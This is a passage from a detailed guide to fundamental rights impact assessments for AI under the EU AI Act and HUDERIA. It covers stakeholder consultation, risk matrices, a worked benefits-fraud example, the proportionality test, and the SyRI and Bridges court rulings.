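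Good consultation also takes time and money. BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement* recommends paying participants, and lists non-disclosure agreements among the obstacles in work on generative AI. Someone who has signed one may be unable to ask their community about the system, which defeats much of the purpose of consulting them.

HUDERIA has a weakness here because it lets the team decide whether to consult anyone and suggests basing the extent of consultation on the COBRA results. A team that overlooked blind nurses in COBRA would have no reason to consult them and might never discover its mistake.

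### A guide for deployers under the AI Act

ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, deals with this problem by making consultation part of every stage. The guide is mainly for public authorities that must carry out a FRIA, though any deployer can use it. It has five phases:

1. planning and scoping
2. assessing and mitigating impacts
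3. deciding whether to deploy the system and publishing a summary of the findings
4. monitoring and review
5. consultation, which runs alongside the other four.

A hospital following the guide could therefore ask disabled nurses which risks to examine before drawing up its list. In the second phase, the team would use scenarios to identify risks. One scenario might involve a nurse returning to work after two years of cancer treatment and applying for a job on a ward. A scenario makes it easier to see a chain of events than a heading such as "equality".

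The ECNL guide gives the decision to deploy its own phase because ECNL says a FRIA must inform such decisions and "not merely justify them after the fact". HUDERIA also allows a team to reject a system, but during triage and again when the team revisits the zero questions. For a public hospital in the EU, the ECNL guide is the more convenient model because it is designed around Article 27. HUDERIA's lists of risk factors would still be useful within it.

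### AI models whose uses are not known in advance

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, makes mapping harder. The nursing filter has one purpose, but a company that develops a large language model may not know whether its customers will use it to write advertisements, answer medical questions or advise asylum seekers. HUDERIA's list of fields is of limited help here because the model does not belong to any one field.

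BSR's guidance starts instead from a list of all internationally recognised human rights. The team considers how the model could affect each right and writes a short statement of every impact it finds. Under privacy, it might write that the model could reveal personal data from its training material, and under the right to seek asylum, that the model could give false information about the asylum process. The team then removes the rights that are not relevant. BSR argues that assessors who rely only on existing lists of AI risks are more likely to overlook impacts, because their own backgrounds influence what they notice.

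One impact can lead to another. If a chatbot reveals someone's address, the violation of privacy may lead to a physical attack. Small harms can also accumulate. One stereotyped picture of a nurse does little damage, but an image generator that produces the same stereotype for millions of people could do much more. Assessors who considered each output separately would miss the cumulative harm.

BSR divides the work between the businesses involved, since each knows different things:

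- Data suppliers examine whether their data represent people fairly, whether those people consented, and how they treat the workers who label the data.
- Developers of the underlying model examine its training, testing and safeguards, and how they release it.
- Companies that build products on the model examine the particular use they have in mind.
- Deployers examine how the product will work in their own organisation.

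The model's developer can describe possible harms only in general terms, and the descriptions should become more specific as it becomes clearer how the model will be used. This works only if developers pass on what they know. For example, a hospital that builds a recruitment assistant on a general model needs to know whether the developer tested it for bias against disabled people.

A company with many products cannot study each one in depth, so BSR suggests a quick screen based on the product and its use, the customer, and the country. A chatbot that helps a museum answer questions about opening hours would probably pass. The sale of a surveillance tool to a police force in a country with weak courts would go to specialists for a full assessment, and a committee could then block the sale or attach conditions. But screening depends on knowing the customer. A developer that lets anyone download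 its model has no sale to examine, so it has to do this work before release.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the approach finds harms because, as BSR acknowledged in February 2025, none of the many standalone AI assessments that it and others had conducted had been published in full. BSR also concedes that human rights focus mainly on individuals and may not capture wider effects on society. HUDERIA partly fills that gap by treating democracy and the rule of law as areas of concern in their own right.

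### Common errors

Many teams list only privacy and discrimination, partly because they often begin with a DPIA. *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments* observes that the guidance on DPIAs says less about rights other than data protection. A team that starts this way could easily miss the nursing filter's possible effect on union members. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI could affect rights beyond even the 23 that the AI Act identifies.

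Another error is to count only users. Companies find users the easiest group to reach, and BSR suggests consulting them through existing user experience research. But the nursing filter's users are recruiters, who might be very pleased with a product that saves them hours of reading. A survey of users would miss the applicants the filter rejects.

Organisations also start too late, often after they have bought the system. By then the hospital has lost much of its bargaining power with the vendor, and the zero questions are awkward because an honest answer might mean writing off the purchase. Article 27 does not prevent this, since it requires a FRIA only before first use. Organisations can also start too early, because, as BSR points out, some risks become clear only once a product's functions have taken shape. A sensible compromise for the hospital would be to consider alternatives before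 inviting bids, assess the actual product before signing the contract, and update the assessment after a trial.

### What HUDERIA cannot do

HUDERIA is not legally binding. A state can join the Council of Europe's AI convention without using it, and using it does not prove that the state has met its obligations under the convention. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), but this did not oblige anyone in the EU to follow HUDERIA. The 2026 resources are neither minimum standards nor examples of best practice, according to their preface. An organisation could therefore skip consultation, stop at triage and still claim to have used HUDERIA.

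Parts of the toolkit were also missing in 2026. The April publication contains detailed resources only for COBRA and refers readers to further materials that the committee had not yet written. By 8 June, the guidance on stakeholder engagement was a draft that needed revision. The committee had discussed a paper on roles and responsibilities and hoped to have a text ready to adopt at its next full meeting, planned for October. Working groups were due to develop guidelines on procurement and a report on how HUDERIA fits with other standards. The committee had postponed work on templates until the other parts were further along. A hospital using the April text therefore has to design its own forms and has no HUDERIA guidelines on what to demand from a vendor before signing a contract.

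## Rating severity and likelihood for each right

After listing the rights a system could affect and the people who hold them, a team has to judge how severe and how likely each impact is. Without ratings, the team would struggle to decide which problem to tackle first, or to show later that a mitigation had reduced the risk. Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers to identify specific risks of harm but contains no method for rating them, so academics and regulators have had to supply one.

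### The four-level matrix

A risk matrix is a table that combines two ratings into one. Mantelero proposed a set of matrices for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) in 2024. The Catalan data protection authority then tried the method with public bodies and companies on four cases, including a system that analyses medical images for cancer treatment and a voice assistant for older people. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*. In May 2026 Mantelero used the method in a guide for researchers seeking EU funding, which the European Commission published with a notice that it is not official EU guidance.

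Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the Catalan authority's model as a reference by 2025, according to an official of the authority cited in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). But Mantelero had a leading part in all three documents, so their agreement does not show that other experts would have chosen the same method.

Assessors rate each right separately on four factors. Likelihood combines probability, which is the chance that the harm occurs, and exposure, which is the share of the people at risk whom it could reach. Severity combines gravity, which is how serious the interference with the right is, and effort, which is how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects. The table shortens the Catalan definitions.

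| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harm is unlikely or very unlikely | Few or very few of the people at risk | Minor | People recover easily, for example after spending time correcting information |
| Medium | Harm may occur | Some of them | Significant | People recover with some difficulty, such as extra costs, fear or stress |
| High | Harm is likely | Most of them | Serious | People recover with serious difficulty, such as financial loss or worse health |
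| Very high | Harm is very likely | Almost all of them | Serious or even irreversible | People do not recover, as with long-term illness or death |

The team then uses the same grid twice to combine the factors in pairs. For likelihood, the columns show levels of probability and the rows show exposure. For severity, the columns show levels of gravity and the rows show effort.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
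|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | L | L/M | L/H | L/VH |
| **Medium** | M/L | M | M/H | M/VH |
| **High** | H/L | H/M | H | H/VH |
| **Very high** | VH/L | VH/M | VH/H | VH |

If both factors have the same level, that level is the result. In a mixed cell, the letters before the slash give the row, the letters after it give the column, and the colour shows which of the four levels results. A final matrix combines likelihood and severity into an overall level for each right. After choosing mitigations, the team rates everything again to find the residual risk. The Catalan authority released free software for the whole procedure in October 2026. The authority's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* puts the same matrices after a DPIA, so an organisation that needs both assessments describes its project only once.

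Risk managers also use matrices with three, five or six levels. Mantelero and colleagues prefer four because an even number leaves no middle option for undecided assessors, and because four levels let assessors give high risks enough attention without dividing low ones too finely. The scale has no zero level, on the assumption in risk theory that some risk always remains.

Assessors estimate likelihood from earlier cases, comparable systems and simulations. For severity, they rely more on legal analysis and usually consider how intense the interference is, what it leads to and how long it lasts. They express the results in words, and the guide of May 2026 likewise has no numeric scores, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*.

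Exposure is a share of the people the system could affect, not of the whole population. Suppose a country of 10 million people has a disability benefit with 10,000 claimants, and a faulty system harms 6,000 of them. That is only 0.06% of the population, but exposure is high because it is 60% of the claimants. The Council of Europe uses the term in much the same way in HUDERIA, and says that people on low incomes may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. Assessors should also record the number of people harmed, because a system that harms 4% of 100 people has the same exposure as one that harms 4% of 10 million.

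The matrix also differs from the UN Guiding Principles in how it treats scope. Gravity corresponds roughly to scale, effort to reversibility and exposure to scope, but the Guiding Principles count scope as part of severity, while the matrix counts exposure as part of likelihood. A slight harm to millions of people could be severe under the Guiding Principles because of its scope alone, but in the matrix it would have low severity and high likelihood. HUDERIA keeps scope within severity and lets each team decide how to combine the ratings, whether by calculation, matrix or written rules. It suggests choosing a method that accounts for both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many.

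Some of the definitions are loose. Very high gravity includes irreversible harm, and very high effort means harm that people cannot overcome, so irreversibility counts twice. This at least errs on the side of caution. Defining high gravity only as "serious" harm is a bigger problem, because two assessors could disagree about the same case.

In the Catalan project, people with suitable experience completed a first round of assessment and mitigation in two or three meetings of three hours each. The method is quick enough for many organisations, if they can find someone with that experience. But two teams might still rate the same system differently.

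Other methods are more quantitative. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) presents FRIAct, a method that combines a questionnaire with a matrix to give each right a semi-quantitative score. The paper applies FRIAct to a credit-scoring case called LoanLens.

### Keeping the ratings of different rights separate

In cybersecurity, risk managers often combine their ratings into one figure for the whole system. Mantelero and colleagues reject this approach for human rights. A system with a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression does not have a medium impact overall, because keeping someone's address safe does not make up for restricting their speech.

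Averaging impact scores across rights can also make a system appear safer when the assessor finds more problems. Suppose an assessor gives low, medium, high and very high impacts the values 1 to 4, and finds a very high impact on one right and a low impact on another. The average is 2.5. If the assessor then finds low impacts on two more rights, the average falls to 1.75.

The team can still compare rights to decide which impact to address first, since ranking one first does not cancel the others. Two rights can conflict, as when a learning platform intrudes on students' privacy but improves their education. The team considers such conflicts only after rating each right, when it applies the proportionality test.

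### Why multiplying scores misleads

Another common shortcut is to multiply severity by likelihood. If each is rated from 1 to 4, an impact with severity 4 and likelihood 1 scores 4, and so does an impact with severity 2 and likelihood 2. An unlikely death could therefore get the same score as a late payment that might happen and would cause some stress.

The numbers show only the order of the ratings. Very high is worse than medium, but the definitions don't make it exactly twice as bad. Other numbers in the same order would give different answers.

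| Values for low, medium, high and very high | Very high severity, low likelihood | Medium severity, medium likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Whether the unlikely death ranks above, level with or below the late payment depends on the labels, even though the facts stay the same.

Multiplication makes more sense when the numbers are real measurements. Statisticians calculate expected risk by multiplying the probability of each possible event by its severity and adding up the results:

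Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is an event, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. If a company has a 30% chance of losing €1,000 and a 70% chance of losing nothing, its expected loss is €300. An insurer with thousands of such customers can rely on that figure because gains and losses even out. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that expected risk fails to capture extreme but improbable harms. Rights also do not even out across people as money does for an insurer, because a person who loses their home through a mistake gets nothing back from the thousands who kept theirs.

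### Severity-first ranking

A team can avoid this blind spot and follow the UN Guiding Principles by ranking impacts by severity and using likelihood only to order those that are equally severe. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall describe a version for regulators, who would set a severity threshold and estimate probability only for the systems above it. This saves money, because measuring probability may require extensive testing or the analysis of billions of records. It also makes the result depend less on guesses about events too rare to have produced useful data.

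Whether severity or likelihood is assessed first affects which systems receive attention. If a tool sent an innocent person to prison about once in ten years, a regulator who discarded improbable harms first might never look at it, while one who started with severity would investigate it straight away.

A matrix does not automatically put severity first. If the final matrix weights severity and likelihood equally, a harm with very high severity and low likelihood gets the same overall level as one with low severity and very high likelihood. An organisation that wants to follow the Guiding Principles needs a matrix that gives severity more weight, or should sort harms by severity before looking at their overall levels. Because exposure counts towards likelihood, the organisation should also check that prioritising severity has not pushed a harm to a very large number of people down the list.

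Gasiola, Cen and Zufall argue that the AI Act puts severity before likelihood. Their best evidence is that it bans some practices however improbable the harm. Where a ban mentions likelihood, as with systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, they interpret it as a secondary test to apply after judging severity. They see the same order in the rules on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that could have severe effects, and a provider can then show that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because harm is improbable.

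The argument is convincing for the outright bans but weaker for Annex III. Lawmakers could have chosen the Annex III uses because harm there is both severe and fairly common, and the list would look the same. The bans also depend on a system's purpose as well as the severity of harm. For example, the Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work but makes an exception for medical and safety reasons.

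Gasiola, Cen and Zufall accept this, and combine severity-first ranking with a balancing analysis. The analysis covers the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. They also accept that a very low probability of harm could move a system from the banned category to the high-risk one.

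The argument has limited legal force for deployers because it concerns how the Act classifies systems, and none of the six elements in Article 27 requires a deployer to rank risks in any particular order. A hospital or bank that multiplied its scores in a FRIA would be using a poor method, but it would not obviously be breaking the Act.

### A fraud model assessed in three ways

Suppose a public authority uses a model to screen 100,000 benefit recipients, 2% of whom are committing fraud. The model flags 1,200 of the 2,000 fraudulent recipients and 3,920 of the 98,000 honest ones. The authority suspends each flagged person's payments until an investigator has checked their case.

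A commercial assessment would start with the authority's budget. The authority recovers €3,000 from each of the 1,200 people it catches, or €3.6 million. The 5,120 checks cost €200 each, or €1.024 million, and 98 of the honest people it flags win compensation of €4,000 each, or €392,000. The authority's net gain is €2.184 million, so the finance director would probably want to keep the model.

That gain depends on the honest people flagged not claiming compensation. Only one in 40 of them receives it. If 644 received it, the gain would disappear, and if all 3,920 did, the authority would lose about €13.1 million. The calculation leaves out the weeks that uncompensated people spend without an income.

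A simple technical assessment would report that 95.3% of the model's classifications are right, but overall accuracy means little when fraud is so rare. A model that never flagged anybody would be right 98% of the time. A good engineer would add that the model finds 60% of the fraud, and that 23% of the people it flags have committed fraud, compared with 2% of people chosen at random. The model is much better than random checks, and a rights assessment should acknowledge this.

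A rights assessment starts with the people whose payments stop. Of the recipients the model flags, 77% are honest. The model wrongly flags only 4% of the 98,000 honest recipients, but that is 3,920 people, while the 60% of the 2,000 dishonest recipients it correctly flags is only 1,200.

The errors are also unequal across ethnic groups. Among the honest recipients, 9,800 belong to an ethnic minority, and the model flags 980 of them, or 10%. It flags 2,940 of the other 88,200, or 3.3%. An honest person in the minority is therefore three times as likely to lose payments. The people wrongly flagged would still be innocent even if fraud were more common in the minority, which might help explain why the model makes more mistakes there.

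### Rating two rights in the example

Before the authority can rate the impact on the rights to social security and equal treatment, it has to decide what event it is measuring. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall compare this to a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains on 40% of days like this one, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case rain at some point is almost certain.

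The benefits model has the same problem. The probability that it wrongly stops payments is low (4%) for one screening of a particular honest person, but very high (practically 100%) for at least one person among all those screened. Exposure is also ambiguous, because the model screens all honest recipients but only 4% of them lose their payments. An assessor could therefore use the same facts to rate both factors low and reach a low likelihood, or to rate both very high and reach a very high likelihood.

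The sensible solution is to define the event once and count the 4% once. Below, probability means the chance that the harm happens to anyone in the group during the year, and exposure means the share of the group that suffers it.

| | Right to social security | Right to equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 98,000 honest recipients | 9,800 honest recipients in the minority |
| Harm | The authority wrongly stops their payments | They face three times the risk that others face |
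| Probability | Very high: wrongful suspensions are certain | Very high: the difference already exists |
| Exposure | Low: 4% lose payments | Very high: the higher risk applies to the whole group |
| **Likelihood** | Mixed (L/VH) | Very high |
| Gravity | High: the payments cover food and rent | High: they face suspicion and hardship because of a protected characteristic |
| Effort | High: late repayment does not undo debts or missed rent | High: they cannot see how the model treats others, so discrimination is hard to prove |
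| **Severity** | High | High |

Since severity is equal, likelihood decides the order. No sensible matrix would rank the mixed pair above one in which both factors are very high, so the authority should deal with unequal treatment first. Another assessor might count only the 980 people who lose payments as suffering discrimination and so rate exposure as low, which would make the likelihood the same for both rights. The table is useful partly because it shows where the two assessors disagree.

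The example also shows why the ratings should stay separate. The authority could remove the inequality by lowering the minority's error rate to 3.3%, but about 3,270 honest people would still lose payments each time. It could also do so by raising everyone else's error rate to 10%, but it would then wrongly flag 9,800 people. That would improve equal treatment but make social security much worse, and averaging the two ratings might hide this.

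Ranking by severity first can change which impact takes priority when the team considers a rarer consequence. Suppose a suspension could leave someone with no savings unable to buy essential medicine, and they could die. Severity is very high because gravity and effort are both very high, while likelihood is low because probability and exposure are both low. Multiplying severity by likelihood on the scale of 1 to 4 gives this impact on the right to life a score of 4, against 12 for unequal treatment. Ranking by severity puts it at the top, so the authority would have to look for a way to protect these people before doing anything else.

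Repeated screening can also change the ratings. If the authority screened the same people every year and the errors were independent, about 65% of honest people in the minority would lose payments at least once in ten years, compared with 29% of the others. In practice the errors might affect the same people each year, because a model that gets someone's circumstances wrong one year may well do so the next. Fewer people would then lose payments, but they would lose them repeatedly, and gravity might rise to very high.

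The error rates are usually estimates. Suppose the 10% came from a test on 200 honest people in the minority, of whom the model flagged 20. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. A cautious assessor would use the top of that range, but someone keen to launch the system might use the bottom, which would make a lower rating easier to justify. Human reviewers could also reduce the number of people who wrongly lose payments by catching some of the wrong flags first.

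### Whether harm to rights can be measured

Some legal scholars doubt that anyone can rate harm to rights this way. Risk is a matter of degree and probability, whereas a court finds that someone either has or has not violated a right. In 2015 van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit argued that merging risk and rights, as EU data protection law does in the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), could change the meaning of both unpredictably and make it hard to determine what a "risk to a right" is. Malgieri and Santos (2025) summarise this argument in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*.

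In the case of the benefits model, a lawyer would normally ask whether the authority had a lawful reason to stop a particular person's payments. Once a table lists the likelihood as 4% and labels it "low", people may instead discuss whether 4% is acceptable. But a low likelihood doesn't make the violation any less serious for the person left without an income.

Gellert has suggested that a risk to a right should mean the risk of failing to comply with data protection principles. This makes the term clearer, because an assessor can estimate the chance that an organisation will break a rule. But it does little to help assessors set priorities, since sending a privacy notice late and leaking someone's medical records could both break the rules.

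Yeung and Bygrave raise a more fundamental difficulty. As Gasiola, Cen and Zufall describe their view, rights are moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. If so, measuring the value of a right seems contradictory, because such boundaries are supposed to stop organisations from weighing rights against their own gains, as in the finance director's calculation.

Rating is also difficult in practice because an invasion of privacy may leave no visible trace, and two people may experience the same intrusion very differently. Different harms are usually compared in terms of money, which suits property much better than freedom of expression. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission said it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least in monetary terms.

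Malgieri and Santos accept much of this criticism but still think measurement is possible and necessary. They distinguish interferences from violations. Interferences range from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and they "can and should be measured". A court may eventually have to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a right was violated, but an organisation needs to know before it launches a system which interferences are closest to being violations. Without usable criteria, they argue, the assessments required by EU digital laws would be meaningless.

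Malgieri and Santos criticize the existing methods because terms such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude" are vague or circular, and because looking only at damage is too narrow. This is a fair criticism of the Catalan definitions, in which high gravity means serious harm. Malgieri and Santos propose more specific parameters, covering objective effects and people's own perceptions, as well as effects on individuals, groups and society. For the benefits model, an assessor might record how many weeks people go without income, how humiliating they find the investigation, and whether others in the minority stop claiming benefits they are entitled to.

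Court rulings provide some support for measuring interferences with rights. The EU Court of Justice must consider how serious an interference is before deciding whether it is proportionate. EU judges have even valued one in money, ordering the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum compensated him for a past wrong, and does not allow an organisation to transfer anyone's data as long as it sets aside €400.

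Gasiola, Cen and Zufall reply to the critics that a law which regulates some systems more strictly than others has to rank them somehow, but needs only an order, not exact quantities. They suggest that court decisions could help to reveal that order, because a court that prefers one right to another shows how much weight it gives them. But a court may put privacy above a company's freedom to do business in one case and below it in the next, because the facts differ. A series of judgments can show which interferences courts consider serious, but it is unlikely to produce a fixed ranking of the rights themselves. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall also warn of "risk hacking", in which organisations choose whichever definitions give them a low rating.

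The critics' objection is much stronger against a single score than against four levels described in words. Mantelero accepts that ratings usually depend on expert judgement, because few of the variables can be measured, and does not claim to measure rights precisely. Malgieri and Santos agree that experts are indispensable, but object that they lack solid guidance. The benefits example involves both measurement and judgement. Anyone with the data can check that the model wrongly flags 10% of one group and 3.3% of another. Whether six weeks without income is "serious" or "significant" is a judgement, and the assessors should write down their reasons so that benefit recipients can challenge them.

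A system with a low rating can still be unlawful. If the authority stopped one person's payments because of their ethnicity, that would be discrimination, even though exposure would be one in 98,000.

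## Testing whether an interference with a right can be justified

Ratings help an organisation decide which impacts to deal with first, but they do not settle whether an impact is lawful. Courts can lawfully impose prison sentences, even though these severely interfere with liberty. A camera that scans a passer-by's face and deletes the image a moment later barely affects that person, but the English Court of Appeal found this kind of scanning unlawful in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) because the rules did not make clear whom the police could look for or where.

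To decide whether an organisation can justify limiting a qualified right, an assessor first checks for a legal basis and then applies the four-part proportionality test. Courts name and divide the stages differently but consider much the same questions.

| Stage | Question | What the assessor should write down |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a published and clear enough rule permit the interference? | The rule, and the limits it places on staff |
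| Legitimate aim | Is the purpose one for which the law allows limits on this right? | One specific purpose, and evidence of the problem |
| Suitability | Does the system help to achieve that purpose? | Test results, compared with the existing process |
| Necessity | Would a less intrusive method work? | Each alternative, including not using AI, and why the organisation rejected it |
| Balance | Is the benefit worth what it costs the people affected? | Who gains, who loses and how much, the safeguards, and the reasons for the conclusion |

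An interference has to pass every stage of the test to be justified. It fails if it has no legal basis, however large its benefit, and it fails if a less intrusive method would work as well, even when the legal basis is clear. In a risk score, by contrast, a good result on one factor can offset a bad result on another.

### Applying the test to the benefits model

In the earlier example, a public authority's fraud model flags 5,120 benefit recipients, of whom 3,920 are honest. The authority stops payments to everyone flagged until an investigator has checked each case.

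The authority almost certainly has a legal power to investigate fraud. The assessor also needs to check whether the law lets the authority stop payments before anyone has found fraud. A general power to "prevent fraud" might not be enough, because recipients could not foresee from that wording that they might lose a month's rent because a computer flagged them.

Protecting public money is a legitimate aim. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights includes the country's economic well-being among the permitted reasons for interfering with private life. The assessor should still describe the aim narrowly, for instance as finding recipients who have not declared their income. If the stated aim is "efficiency", almost any system will seem suitable and no alternative will seem good enough.

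The model is suitable because 23% of the people it flags have committed fraud, compared with 2% of recipients chosen at random. This stage mainly rules out tools that do not work.

At the necessity stage, the assessor might first consider random checks. Investigators would have to check about 60,000 people, 58,800 of them honest, to find the same 1,200 fraudulent recipients, so this would intrude on far more people than the model does. A better alternative is to keep the model but continue paying everyone until the check is complete. Investigators would carry out the same 5,120 checks and catch the same 1,200 people. The authority would pay those people for a few weeks longer and might not get all the money back, but it would still achieve most of its aim. The suspensions therefore probably fail the necessity test, though the model may pass.

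If the authority drops the suspensions, the assessor has less harm to weigh at the last stage. Investigators would still look into the affairs of 3,920 honest people, and honest people in the ethnic minority would still be three times as likely to be among them. The authority would have to justify both the intrusion and this difference. If the model used ethnicity itself as a reason for suspicion, the authority would have almost no chance of justifying the difference, because the European Court of Human Rights does not accept differences in treatment based solely or decisively on ethnic origin.

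### What cannot be balanced

The test does not apply to absolute rights, such as freedom from torture. In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), police threatened a kidnapper with severe pain because they believed the boy he had taken was still alive. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation even though the officers were trying to save his life. If judges had weighed the threat against its purpose, the police could probably have justified it. An absolute prohibition exists to settle such cases in advance, when nobody is under pressure to find an exception.

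Qualified rights also have a core that governments cannot weigh against other interests. Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to be proportionate and to respect the right's "essence". In its 2015 *Schrems* judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications would violate the essence of the right to private life. The reasoning is that such a law goes beyond limiting the right, because it would leave people with very little of it.

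Courts have not defined where the core of a right begins, so an assessor can often say only that a measure might reach it. A rule that let the benefits authority permanently cut off someone's entire income, with no appeal, would arguably reach the core of both the right to social security and the right to an effective remedy. The assessor should raise such concerns before weighing the measure's advantages, because no advantage could justify interfering with the core of a right.

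### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a legal instrument the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority could ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to link their files. A risk model then gave people points for each suspicious indicator, with more points for rarer ones. If the total passed a threshold and staff agreed the case deserved attention, the minister issued a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating.

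The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including tax, housing and property records. The government announced each project in its official gazette, but did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a risk report about them. It could keep a report for up to two years, and people could find out whether they were in the register only by asking. A coalition of civil society organisations sued the State, and the country's trade union federation joined the case.

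The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), left open whether the law was clear enough to serve as a legal basis, because it had already concluded that the law failed at a later stage of the test. Nobody disputed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The court also accepted that the need to act was pressing, based on the State's uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI had produced no results and that stricter checks on new applications would be enough. The court replied that the State did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked, and that the claimants had not shown that stricter checks would remove the need for it.

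The legislation failed the balancing test, mainly because of secrecy. The State described the risk model as a simple decision tree but refused to disclose it, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check this description, and people who were the subject of a risk report could hardly challenge the report. The judges accepted that the State was not using deep learning at the time, but took into account that the law would have allowed it to.

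Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. Staff looked for false positives, but the judges found this insufficient because the final selection was also secret. Each public body decided for itself whether a project needed its data, and no independent body reviewed beforehand whether the whole project was justified. The State had done a DPIA for the legislation but not for individual projects, and the judges did not accept its explanation because it had run only about five projects under the law.

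The Hague District Court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect on the claimant organisations or the people they represented. It refused to order the State to publish the risk models or destroy all the data it had collected.

The State lost the SyRI case because nobody outside it could check whether the interference was proportionate. The judges did not need to find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone or count wrongful risk reports. An assessor who cannot examine a model should therefore record that the system has not passed the balance stage, instead of treating the lack of evidence as a sign of low risk. The judges left some room for confidential models, saying that further legal safeguards might compensate for the lack of insight into them. One obvious safeguard would be an independent review before each project.

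### The Bridges judgment

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at public events about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras captured the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist of several hundred people. If the software found no match, it deleted the facial data almost immediately. If it found a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone intervened. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people of no interest to them.

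Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. On the shopping street, the software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. A lower court rejected Bridges's whole claim, and he appealed.

The Court of Appeal decided the case at the first stage. It accepted that published police policies can count as law for this purpose, and that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law must be. Facial recognition required more precision than ordinary photography because it automatically processes sensitive data about large numbers of people, and the policies were not precise enough. One category on the watchlist was people "where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone the police were interested in.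 The documents also described the kinds of event at which the police had used the system but set no rule about where they could use it.

A description of current practice is therefore not a legal basis. Similarly, the judges regarded deleting the facial data of people who did not match as a crucial safeguard, and hoped that the rules would in future require it instead of just describing it.

Since the interference had no adequate legal basis, the judges did not need to consider proportionality, but they did because they had heard full argument. Bridges disputed only whether the police had struck a fair balance. The judges found that they had, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was negligible. Bridges' lawyers argued that the effect on everyone else who walked past should count too. The judges replied that a very slight impact carries no more weight because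 many people experience it, and that the balancing exercise is "not a mathematical one" but calls for judgement.

This part of the ruling is hard to reconcile with the UN Guiding Principles, under which the number of people affected is part of severity. But the judges were considering two particular deployments and their effect on one man. They accepted that it may be right to consider the effect on everyone when someone challenges a general policy. An assessor usually examines a policy before it starts, so it would be a mistake to leave out the other 499,999 faces.

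The police had also carried out a DPIA, in which they recognised that the system might intrude on privacy and explained why they thought this was justified. The judges nevertheless found the DPIA deficient, because the police had assumed that their use of the system was lawful and so had not addressed the excessive discretion given to officers. An error about the legal basis can invalidate the rest of an assessment.

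Finally, the police had breached their duty to consider equality, because they had never properly investigated whether the software was biased. One officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and seen no sign of bias. The software had wrongly flagged 124 men and 84 women, but the officer did not know how many men and women had walked past. If the numbers were equal, the software was more likely to flag a man wrongly, but if three men passed for every woman, it was about twice as likely to flag a woman wrongly. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, and the judges held that commercial confidentiality did not excuse a public authority from its duty. They noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

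The judges declared that the use of the system had been unlawful on these points, and the police did not appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's press summary. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition. After the ruling, police forces could continue using the technology under clearer rules.

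### Later developments in facial recognition

The European Court of Human Rights considered facial recognition in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. The police identified him from images posted online, apparently with facial recognition, and then located him using metro cameras. A Russian court fined him for not notifying the authorities of a solo demonstration. The European Court strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but went on to find that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was not necessary in a democratic society. It held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. The offence was minor and endangered nobody, so the case for using the technology was much weaker than in Cardiff, where the police were looking for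 people wanted by the courts.

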